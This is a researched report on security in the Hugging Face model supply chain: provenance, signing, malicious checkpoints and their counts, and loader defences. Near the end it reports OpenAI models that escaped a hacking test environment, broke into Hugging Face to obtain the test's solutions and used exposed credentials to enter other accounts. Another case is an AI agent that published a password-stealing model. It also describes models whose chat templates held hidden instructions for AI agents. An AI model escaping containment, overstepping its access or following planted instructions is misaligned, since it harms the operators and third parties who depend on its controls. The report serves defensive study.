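| Signed commits | Impersonation, tampering and denial | 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%) |
| Permissions within organizations | Unintended access | Any member with write access could change all of the organization's models |
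| ClamAV scanning | Known malware | No models flagged |
| Choosing a model by its commit hash | Unexpected changes | Not measured, because it happens on users' computers |

The sixth defense was the model's own documentation, or model card, which owners often left incomplete.

A verified badge helped users who saw one, but users could infer little from its absence. About 97% of organizations were unverified, so an impostor without a badge looked normal, and anyone who refused to use unverified organizations' models would have had to avoid most of the hub. Owners used signatures even less, and only two verified organizations had a repository with any signed commits.

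The ClamAV result could mean that the hub had no malware or that the scanner could not recognize it. The demonstration model from 2022 shows that the second explanation is at least partly right.

These figures describe the much smaller hub of about August 2022.

### Does popularity drive selection?

The idea that popularity matters more to users than maintenance or quality came from those 12 interviews. Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, reviewed 18 earlier papers and found no large-scale measurement that supported it, so they made two of their own. (Four of the five researchers had also worked on the interview study.)

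First, they compared the 1,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face at four dates between 2022 and April 2024. About half of the list changed from one date to the next, although they had expected a "rich get richer" pattern in which popular models stay popular. Over the four dates, 2,535 different models appeared in the top 1,000, compared with 1,127 packages in the top 1,000 of npm, the main registry for JavaScript code.

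This is weaker evidence against popularity than it may seem, because new models improve on old ones so quickly that users could always choose popular models and still switch every few months. It does show that popular models are often new, so fewer people have had time to find problems with them.

The second test counted descendants, the models that other people have fine-tuned from a given model and published with its name as their base. Among the 15,000 most popular models, those with more downloads tended to have more descendants, but the relationship was weak. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the best-fit line had a slope of 0.15, which means roughly that

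descendants ∝ downloads^0.15.

A model with a thousand times as many downloads as another would then have 1000^0.15 ≈ 2.8 times as many descendants. People who build on models evidently consider much besides popularity. But the count excludes people who use a model privately or never publish the result, and they may behave differently.

Jones and colleagues also found that the 1,000 most popular models in this group had significantly better documentation than the 1,000 least popular. Users may prefer well-documented models, or good models may attract users first, which gives their owners more reason to write documentation. The researchers acknowledged that they could not separate these explanations. For part of the documentation score, they asked GPT-4 whether a model card had five sections, such as instructions and limitations. A card copied word for word from another model would get the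 same result on this part as the original.

### A false OpenAI release

An attacker did copy a card in the spring of 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. Its card was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The one important difference was that the readme told users to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows, or `python loader.py` on other systems.

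The harmful code was in `loader.py`, an ordinary Python script next to the model files. The script first printed fake training output. It then called a function that turned off a security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public website, and ran it on Windows in a hidden window. The function was named `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, which sounds like a hash check. The program eventually downloaded stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Linux and Mac computers, the attack failed silently.

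Users ran the script themselves, so neither a safe weights format nor leaving `trust_remote_code` off would have protected them. The clearest warning was the account's name, Open-OSS rather than OpenAI.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, called these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence is strong for the likes. All but 10 of the 667 accounts had names that fit one of two patterns, either a first name, a last name and three digits (504 accounts) or an adjective, a noun and four digits (153 accounts).

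HiddenLayer published no comparable analysis of the downloads. More than 13,000 downloads an hour is suspicious for a repository from an unknown account, but topping the trending list would also have attracted real people. It is not known how many of them ran the script.

Some of the suspicious accounts followed another user, `anthfu`, who had uploaded six repositories on April 24 whose names referred to well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. These repositories contained nearly the same loader, which fetched its commands from the same address. Hugging Face removed the false OpenAI repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

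### False Qwen2 models

The next large case involved 31 malicious repositories that the company Pluto Security found under seven Hugging Face accounts, as Antipov (2026) described in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, a Russian news report from October 31. The campaign began in September. The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, an Alibaba language model, and aimed them at people who run models on GPU servers.

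Here the harmful code was in Python files that came with the supposed models. If a user had set `trust_remote_code`, the code ran before any weights loaded. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server, disguised it as a Linux system process, and restarted it if someone stopped it. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, a connection that let the attacker run commands on the machine.

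Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after Pluto reported the first group, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's report came out, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

By October 28, `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads, out of just over 32,000 for the whole campaign. Antipov reports no evidence that the attacker inflated the count, and none that rules it out. Pluto's researchers warned that downloads are not the same as infected servers, but the attack did have some victims. The researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. They estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

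*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), by halaali198, describes an unrelated fake Qwen2 model that had appeared in March. This one did hide its code in a pickle file, which opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, about a third of the size of a simple classifier for handwritten digits. Anyone who checked the size would have known it could not be a language model, but a program that downloads models by name doesn't alert the user when a file is unusually small.

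### When reputation is a reasonable guide

Users can reasonably rely on reputation, for example by downloading Google's BERT because Google made it and many thousands of people have used it for years. Nobody can inspect every file, and hardly anyone could do it well. Known attacks are also rare. Düzgün scanned all of the nearly 3.3 million public model repositories in November 2026 and reported five malicious ones.

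BERT's reputation is good evidence that it is safe because the account that publishes it belongs to the organization users have in mind, and that organization would suffer if it distributed malware. Many people have also used the same files for long enough that somebody would probably have noticed a problem. The false OpenAI release had neither advantage, since it was less than a day old and its apparent link to OpenAI was copied text.

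Even long use is less reassuring when the harm is hard to see. A cryptocurrency mining program slows down a server, so an administrator may investigate. But a program that copies passwords once and then loads a working model might go unnoticed for months while users keep recommending the model.

For a new repository, sudden popularity can even be a bad sign. In an invented example, 2 of 200,000 new repositories are malicious, and one of the two attackers buys enough fake downloads to reach the trending list. One in 10,000 honest repositories also gets there, so the list includes about 20 honest newcomers and 1 malicious one. The chance of picking a malicious repository is 1 in 100,000 among all the new ones, but about 1 in 21 among the new ones on the list. The real proportions are unknown, but new repositories on the list are riskier than new repositories in general whenever attackers can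 buy attention more easily than honest authors can earn it.

Reputation is also tied to a name, and the files under that name can change. Other people's experience with a checkpoint is therefore most useful to someone who pins the same commit they used.

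## Can a published checkpoint be traced to its origin?

A user who pins a commit gets the same files every time, but the commit identifier doesn't show where those files came from. To trace a checkpoint, the user has to answer four questions, each with a different tool:

| Question | Tool | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Is the file unchanged? | A hash | Who chose the file, and whether it is harmless |
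| Who published it? | A digital signature | How the signer made the model, or where they got it |
| Which model does it come from? | The base model that the owner declares | Whether the declaration is true and complete |
| What data and code produced it? | A model card or training log | Whether the developer really used them |

The answers don't depend on one another. If someone copies Google's BERT into a new account and signs it, the weights are unchanged and the signature is valid, but the signer did not train the model. Hashes and signatures can answer the first two questions. For the other two, users mostly rely on what the owner has written, and most owners on Hugging Face write very little.

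### How many models name a parent?

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines one model as a descendant of another if its developer started with the other model's weights and then trained, merged or compressed them. Sharing an architecture or code is not enough. On Hugging Face, owners can name the parent in a metadata field called `base_model`. The field is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA*, a report on their tool for tracing models.

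Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face on June 25, 2025. They found 540,838 models with a declared parent. About 79% of these were fine-tuned versions, 19% were quantized (compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits), and 2% were merges of several models. The number of models with no recorded parent was therefore

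1,817,398 − 540,838 = 1,276,560,

or 70% of the total. (The researchers also give 540,838 as the number of relations between models. Merges have at least two parents, so they seem to have counted one relation per derived model.) *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a license audit, has a similar result: 29.6% of 1,922,385 models had a `base_model` tag.

Some models have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch. To see how often a blank field was an omission, Chen and colleagues checked 378 models by hand, drawn from the most downloaded tenth of text-generation models. Of these, 201 declared no parent, but 79 of the 201 did have one. The other 177 declared a parent, and only five of them were wrong. So a declared parent was correct 97.2% of the time, but owners had correctly declared only

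172 ÷ (172 + 79) = 68.5%

of the parents that the reviewers found. Even Google had left the field blank for `gemma-2b-it`, a version of its own Gemma model.

The reviewers relied on official documentation and their own expertise, so they could have missed a parent that the developer had hidden. They also looked only at popular models, which tend to have better documentation. The true share of missing parents across the hub could well be higher.

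Records also disappear when owners delete parent models. Over 17 weeks in 2025, owners deleted an average of 127 parent models a week, which left about 528 descendants a week that nobody could trace through the hub.

### Model cards and licenses

Researchers proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that describe a model's purpose, training data, tests and limits. Hugging Face supplies a template, and owners mostly fill it in by hand or leave it empty. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 39.6% of models on the hub had any documentation.

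Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) looked at what goes wrong when someone tries to use this documentation to trace models. For *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, they collected data on 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets in July 2024. Many references were ambiguous or out of date:

- In 16,477 cases, an owner named a parent without saying whose model it was. "roberta-base" probably meant Facebook's model, but 39 other models had the same name.
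- At least 596 models had changed their names, and references to the old names did not update.
- In 34,159 cases, a model's declared dataset matched nothing public on the hub. Some of these datasets were probably private or deleted, and others may have been typing errors.

Popular models also had gaps in their documentation. The model card for an OpenAI image model with more than 5.8 million downloads contained little besides some training settings and software versions.

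A user who doesn't know a model's parent also can't tell which license conditions apply, because some licenses impose conditions on every model built from the original. Only 37.8% of the models declared a license in a form that software could read, and 4,419 had the license tag "Unknown". Stalnaker and colleagues checked the 100 most downloaded models without a license tag and found a license for only 16, usually by following a link to GitHub.

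Training data is the least documented part of a checkpoint's origin. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that only 7.1% of models had a dataset named in their metadata. Chen and colleagues found no dataset listed for 285 of the 371 popular models that should have had one. Even when a card names a dataset, users have only the owner's word that the developer used it and nothing else.

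### From Mistral-7B to a quantized merge

NeuralPipe-7B-slerp is a language model with an unusually well-documented family. Suppose a user downloads a quantized copy of it from a third party. The copy has this history:

1. The French company Mistral AI trained Mistral-7B from scratch.
2. Other developers fine-tuned it. One of the resulting models was NeuralHermes.
3. Someone merged NeuralHermes with a second Mistral fine-tune to make NeuralPipe, and published the recipe.
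4. The third party quantized NeuralPipe to about 4 bits per weight and saved it as a GGUF file, the format that llama.cpp uses.

In a simplified, invented example, a single weight starts at 0.500 in Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning changes it to 0.503 in NeuralHermes and 0.498 in the other model, and an equal merge averages these to 0.5005. To quantize the weight, the third party stores a whole number and a shared scale. If the scale is 0.05, the weight is stored as 10, and the user's computer calculates 10 × 0.05 = 0.500. Rounding has removed all trace of the two fine-tunes from this weight. Much of the evidence survives in the model's other weights, about seven billion of them, but each file in the chain has a different hash, so the user can't connect the files by comparing hashes.

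Working backward from the last file, the user could check the following:

| Link in the chain | What the user can do | What usually remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe to the quantized copy | Compare the weights, or repeat the quantization | That nobody made small changes, unless the repeated file matches exactly |
| Two fine-tunes to NeuralPipe | Repeat the merge with the published recipe, or estimate the recipe from the weights | Very little, if the repeated merge matches |
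| Mistral-7B to NeuralHermes | Compare the weights | Which data and code the developer used |
| Training data to Mistral-7B | Check that the file comes from Mistral AI | What was in the data, which the company has not published |

Quantization involves no training, which should make it easier to repeat, but its exact result can depend on how the quantizing program was built. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, some programs round once and others round twice, and near a tie the difference can change which number the file stores. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None fully recorded the environment in which the publisher had built the quantizing program, including the compiler and processor type.

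Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files. When they added two details the cards had omitted, the rounding setting and the publisher's choice of precision for each tensor, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

The merge is easier to verify because NeuralPipe's author published its recipe. Bin Adil and Aamir could even recover the recipe from the weights. Their tool, modelDNA, reads a few hundred megabytes from fixed positions in each model. If *y* is the list of sampled weights from the merged model and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the lists from its parents, the tool looks for the proportions that best satisfy

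*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂, with *α*₁ + *α*₂ = 1.

NeuralPipe combines its parent models in proportions that vary from layer to layer. For the attention layers, the tool's estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the published values. However, the user has to know which parents to test. If the candidates are wrong, the tool still gives proportions, but they don't describe the real recipe.

### What weights reveal about ancestry

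Comparing weights works for ordinary fine-tunes because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. In modelDNA's test on real models, the tool chose the correct parent for all 13 scored models and reported no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) used a different score, which ranked every descendant in its main benchmarks above every independently trained model. These results are good, but the samples were small and the tests did not include a determined attempt to fake a model's origin.

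An owner who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange or rotate its weights without changing its answers, which defeats the simplest comparisons. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an older one's outputs, leaves no shared weights to find. Similarity also doesn't show which of two related models came first, and *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats finding the order as a separate problem from recognizing that they are related. For models whose weights are private, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method that uses only the probabilities a model assigns to given texts.

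Such evidence can be disputed. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir have their tool report only that weights are "statistically consistent" with a particular origin, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

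### How model signing works

A signature can identify a publisher much more firmly than a similarity score can identify a parent. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a public key that anyone can use to check their signatures. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a stable version of a tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, that users of model hubs had no way to trace a model to its creator.

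That June, the group published the signature format as a standard, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Signing a model with files *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on takes three steps:

1. Compute a hash *H*(*f*ᵢ) for each file.
2. List the files and their hashes in a manifest, *m*.
3. Compute the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*) and save it with the manifest in a separate file.

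The user checks the signature *s* with the public key, hashes the downloaded files, and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. An intruder on the server could replace a file and its published hash, but couldn't sign the altered manifest without the private key. The manifest can also cover configuration files and Python code.

Sigstore, a free signing service, lets people sign files without managing a long-lived key. They log in with an account such as a work email address, and the service issues a short-lived certificate for that identity. Sigstore also keeps a public log of signatures. According to *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, users can check a signed file with the help of this log.

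IBM's *Signature verification* page shows how this works for Granite, IBM's family of open models. The user runs a command that includes the address `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and the location of IBM's login service. The user has to know both, preferably from somewhere other than the model's own repository. An attacker can produce a valid signature with another email address, which would fool a user who accepts any valid signature. IBM still describes model signing as experimental.

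IBM's signature covers only the files IBM signed. One of the models Liu and Tsai studied was a quantized copy of Granite 4.2 3B from an outside publisher. That publisher could sign the copy, but the signature would not show that the copy was faithfully made from IBM's weights. Showing that requires repeating the quantization, which Liu and Tsai managed for this model only after adding details missing from its model card.

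An OMS signature also doesn't yet include a standard record of training data or hardware. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add one with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes tamper-proof metadata records. A signed record would make it harder for a developer to later change its account of how a model was trained, but that account could still be false from the start.

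### How many models are signed?

Very few published checkpoints are signed, as far as anyone has measured. Jiang and colleagues reported that 0.21% of Hugging Face repositories had signed commits, but that figure dates from around 2022 and does not count OMS signatures. Outsiders could not easily check the signed commits either. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website's own label for whether a signature was valid.

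Some large companies have since begun to sign their models. IBM said in *Granite 4 bets big on small models* that it was signing all Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face. Nvidia signs models in its NGC catalog using the OMS standard and marks them with a "Signed" badge. Nobody seems to have published a count of OMS signatures across Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether signing has spread much beyond large companies.

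### When an account name changes hands

When a model has no signature, most users identify its publisher by the account name before the slash. But when someone deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how an attacker can register the old account name, create a model with the same name as the original, and wait for programs that still request it.

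An attacker can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and publish a model at the old address. If the owner only deleted the account, requests for the model fail until the attacker registers the name, so users have some chance to notice. If the owner first transferred the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so they keep working. Once the attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model. A company that moves its models after a merger and then deletes its old account could expose users to this attack without realizing it.

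Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two commercial services that let customers run Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments that ran them. The Vertex AI environment was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They then removed the harmful code from the Vertex AI model.

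The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared. The scans protect Vertex AI's customers, but the researchers also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. As of September 2025, they still considered the problem a threat to anyone who downloads models by name alone.

Pinning a full commit identifier helps because the attacker's new repository won't contain the old commit, so the download should fail. A signature also helps if the user checks for a particular signer, since registering an old account name doesn't give the attacker the previous owner's key or email account.

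### Why retraining rarely settles the question

A skeptical user could try to test a developer's account by repeating the training. Cost is the first obstacle. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that IBM trained its Granite 4.0 models on a dataset of 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a model with 3 billion weights, one of the smaller sizes in the family, a single pass over the data would take

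6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations.

A data-center GPU sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would need about 31 years. A thousand of them could finish in under two weeks, but few people would pay for that to check a free file's origin.

To repeat the training, the user also needs the same data. Published descriptions of Granite's data list several public collections along with "other business-focused sources", which isn't enough to rebuild the dataset. Most fine-tunes take much less compute to repeat, but their owners often don't name the dataset.

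Even with the data and the money to retrain the model, the user would normally get different weights, as with the Jena team's ImageNet networks. Liu and Tsai had the same problem with a much simpler calculation. Using a published model and the same text its publisher had used, they recalculated the numbers that estimate how important each weight is. None of the 186 sets of values matched the publisher's exactly. The typical difference was only about 5 parts in 100,000, but using the new values changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model.

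So if a retrained model differs from the published one, the user has learned almost nothing. The weights would almost certainly differ if the developer's account were false, but they would almost certainly differ if it were true as well:

P(different weights | true account) ÷ P(different weights | false account) ≈ 1.

An exact match between a retrained copy and the published model would be strong evidence, but users can rarely expect one. Similar accuracy is weaker evidence, because a developer could add a few poisoned training examples that make the model misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase. The published model could then score as well on every ordinary benchmark as a copy retrained without those examples.

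A developer can leave better evidence of a model's origin by signing files during training, as Maruseac and colleagues recommend, and by keeping the logs and intermediate checkpoints. Someone who downloads the finished model years later can't create that record.

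## How often have shared models carried malicious code?

Known malicious models are rare on Hugging Face, though no count can include attacks that nobody noticed. Published counts range from about 1.5 to nearly 37,000 per million repositories, mainly because researchers counted different things. The highest includes every model with a suspicious feature, while the lowest comes from a search for two particular kinds of attack.

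### Three counts and their denominators

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a scanner called MalHug, which the team ran for about three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The copy held 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets as of July 12, 2024. The team found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset loading scripts (Python programs that prepare a dataset for use). These had been published between March 2022 and June 2024, so the findings cover more than two years of uploads.

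Protect AI, a security company that scans files for Hugging Face, reported far more. By April 1, 2025, it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to its report *4M Models Scanned*.

The lowest and newest count comes from Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark and scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026. Five were malicious, and all five contained GGUF files. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 repositories contained GGUF files.

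| Count | What it includes | Found | Scanned | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, models | Malicious code, including demonstrations | 91 | 705,991 | 129 |
| Zhao and colleagues, datasets | Malicious loading scripts | 9 | 176,386 | 51 |
| Protect AI | Models with an unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | 1.41 million | 36,700 (3.7%) |
| Düzgün, all repositories | Two kinds of attack | 5 | 3,273,389 | 1.5 |
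| Düzgün, GGUF repositories only | Two kinds of attack | 5 | 226,310 | 22 |

The highest rate is about 24,000 times the lowest. Zhao and colleagues looked for different attacks than Düzgün did, so the drop from 129 per million in 2024 to 1.5 per million in 2026 is not evidence that the hub became safer.

### Why most warnings are not attacks

MalHug's results show that the number of warnings can be very different from the number of attacks. The program first searched for functions that attackers often use, such as those that run commands or open network connections. It then extracted the suspicious code without running it and traced how data moved through that code. For example, code that collects information about a computer and sends it to an outside server is more suspicious than code that does only one of these things. Finally, researchers reviewed the results by hand.

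The search for functions produced 3,960 matches in the models, including 3,775 for `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Hugging Face labels `getattr` unsafe because an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it. The search also found 72 Keras Lambda layers, which can hold Python code. Of the 91 malicious models, 15 used Lambda layers and the other 76 used pickle or a related format.

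Protect AI's 3.7% is closer to a measure of scanner matches than of attacks, because a flagged issue need not be malicious. The company found nearly seven issues per flagged model. In an older count, it found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models had functions that could execute arbitrary code during loading or inference, whether or not their creators intended harm.

JFrog, another security company, advertises that its analysis removes 96% of the false positives from Hugging Face's existing scanners. That is the share of false warnings removed, not the share of warnings that are false. If 500 of 1,000 warnings were false, removing 96% of the false ones would leave 520 warnings. If 990 were false, it would leave about 50. JFrog's figure is consistent with either case, so it can't be used to estimate how many of Protect AI's 51,700 models contained attacks.

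Even the 91 models include some that researchers made as harmless demonstrations, and it isn't always obvious which ones. One account had published ten models labeled "for research use" with a warning not to download them. Zhao and colleagues still counted them as malicious, because loading one connected the user's computer to an outside server and let whoever ran that server control the computer.

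### What the scans could not find

MalHug mainly checked pickle files, Keras Lambda layers and dataset loading scripts. It was not designed to examine the Python modules that come with some models, where the attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models later put harmful code. Zhao and colleagues also treated GGUF as a safe format. Of the repositories, 133,058 contained no model, only a readme and a Git settings file. Leaving those out raises the rate from 129 to 159 per million.

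Düzgün looked for harmful instructions in chat templates and for data hidden after the last tensor in a GGUF file. Chat templates are small programs that format a conversation before the model reads it, and models in formats other than GGUF can have them too. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan parsed 572,184 templates.

In a repository without GGUF files, the scan may have covered the chat template, if there was one, but there is no evidence that it covered pickle files or Python modules, which attackers have used far more often. So 1.5 per million is not the rate of malicious models for the whole hub. The 22 per million figure has a better denominator but still covers only two kinds of attack.

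A scan also misses anything Hugging Face has already removed. Düzgün's scan could not count the 13 repositories from another attack that the company had disabled two days earlier, or the fake OpenAI release it had removed more than six months earlier.

Zhao and colleagues found more malicious files from the first half of 2024 than from earlier periods. Removals may explain part of this apparent rise in attacks, because people had had more time to find and delete the older files. Users were also uploading more models of every kind.

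### Downloads, executions and victims

A malicious upload does harm only when someone downloads it and the harmful part runs. Düzgün's headline turns 2,428 downloads into more than 2,400 "victims", though he notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) criticized the headline for this reason and noted that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

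There were probably far fewer infections than downloads. Two of the models, with 1,946 downloads between them, contained a hidden Windows program that could steal passwords and give an attacker control of the computer. The program started only if the user ran a command that the model printed in its answers, not when the model was loaded. The models began printing this command only after the attacker changed their chat templates on November 26, a day before Düzgün reported the download figures. People who had downloaded the files earlier received the program without the instruction that led users to run it.

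The other three models, with 482 downloads, had hidden instructions for AI agents. The attack could work only if an agent followed them and had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script that the agent was supposed to download, so its effect is unknown.

The downloads continued after the report, and Faisal gives a total of 2,807 for November 28. By the next day Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick found a copy of one model on Ollama, another model-sharing service, where it had 173 downloads.

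ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that JFrog reported on November 24, 2026, in which an AI agent published a fake Llama model containing a program that steals passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test, and sent the agent's access key and database password to Hugging Face. No other victims are known, and JFrog has not identified the person who directed the agent.

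Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which contained no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning about it, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no stolen data from anyone else. The account presented only two of the 13 repositories as usable models. Nine were tests of one part of the loading software, and two were for storing stolen data. A count of malicious repositories therefore depends on which of these types the researcher includes.

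Download counts were an equally poor guide to the number of victims of the false OpenAI release and the false Qwen2 models.

### The intrusion that began with a dataset

A count of malicious models would not include the most serious known incident of 2026, because it began with a dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) explains that a malicious dataset made one of the company's data-processing machines run code. The intruder then collected credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

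Hugging Face found that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked its published software packages and found them clean. At the time of the disclosure, it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customers' data.

The intruder was an automated system that carried out many thousands of actions. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the system was made up of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. The models escaped the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. OpenAI later reported that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

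This was an unusual attacker, but attacks through datasets were already known. Zhao and colleagues had found that only 6,578 of the datasets they scanned had loading scripts, so the nine malicious ones amounted to

9 ÷ 6,578 ≈ 0.14%,

or about 1 in 730. That is about ten times the rate for models. Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison suggests that people who worried only about model files were overlooking a similar danger.

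### The chance of an attack and its cost

The risk from an ordinary download is probably very small. Suppose a share *p* of models is malicious, and a user loads *n* models chosen at random. The chance of loading at least one malicious model is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At Zhao and colleagues' rate, *p* = 0.000129, a user who loads 100 models has a 1.3% chance of loading at least one malicious model. A company whose software loads 1,000 has about a 12% chance.

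Hardly anyone chooses models at random, though. The risk is much lower than these figures imply for people who use only well-known models from their original publishers, and it may be higher for those who try new models from unknown accounts. All five models that Düzgün found were advertised as versions without the usual restrictions on what a model will answer, and users often have to get such versions from someone other than the original developer.

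The cost of an attack varies even more than its probability. If an attack would cause a loss *L*, the expected loss from loading one randomly chosen model is *p* × *L*, assuming that loading is enough to trigger the attack. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, the expected loss is 13 cents for a hypothetical student who would lose $1,000 in time and repairs, and $1,290 for a hypothetical company that would lose $10 million. The student might therefore reasonably ignore a risk that the company should spend money to reduce.

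An attacker with one target also needs only one successful download. The second model in the JFrog case searched for settings that, according to ThreatRoundup, look like those of one specific platform for running models. A targeted attack like this could do great damage without the model appearing on a list of popular models, and few outsiders would have a reason to examine the file.

Nobody knows how many malicious models the scans missed. Zhao and colleagues had no reliable collection of known malicious files to test MalHug on, so they could not measure what share of malicious models it would catch. If it caught half, the true number in 2024 was 182. If it caught only a tenth, the number was 910, or about 1 in 780 models. Malicious models would still have been rare at that rate, but a company that loaded 1,000 models at random would have had about a 72% chance of loading at least one.

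## How have hubs and frameworks tried to make loading safer?

To protect people who load strangers' models, Hugging Face and the developers of the main frameworks have introduced file formats that hold only numbers, loaders that refuse to call unapproved functions, and scanners that check files on the hub. With these protections, authors have to convert their files, users of old checkpoints get errors, and anyone who sees a warning has to find out whether it is real. The protections deal mainly with the model file, and in 2026 researchers showed that an attacker could run code through the settings file next to it.

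### Files that hold only numbers

Safetensors gives the strongest protection for the weights themselves, because the file holds only raw numbers and a header that describes them. The header tells the loader which bytes to copy and how to arrange them. Unlike a pickle file, it cannot name a function to call. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have reviewed the format.

Authors can't save a whole model in a safetensors file, so they have to publish the architecture separately or use one that the user's library already includes. The file also can't record that two layers share an array, as they do in many language models. Pickle preserves this sharing automatically, but with safetensors the architecture code has to restore it.

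Hugging Face built a service that converts PyTorch files to safetensors for authors and offers the result to the repository's owner as a pull request. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model. The service had to load the original pickle file to convert it, and in February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could use that step to hijack the service.

Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of these pull requests. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open. Many of the owners who left requests open had probably stopped maintaining their models rather than rejected the change, but their users still had only the old file. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

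Repositories that accepted a conversion rarely removed the pickle file. In a sample of 1,032 older repositories, 394 (98.7%) of those that had converted kept their old PyTorch files. This helps people whose programs expect the old format, but anyone can still load the riskier file by name.

### How common is safetensors?

Siddiq and colleagues cite a figure of 6.6% for models that use safetensors. It comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which gives it as a share of models released with weights. The figure could understate how common the format is, because the dataset contains the metadata and model cards of 1.86 million models but not the model files, so it could miss models whose metadata doesn't mention safetensors. The figure also counts every model equally, regardless of how many people download it.

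Counts of popular models look very different:

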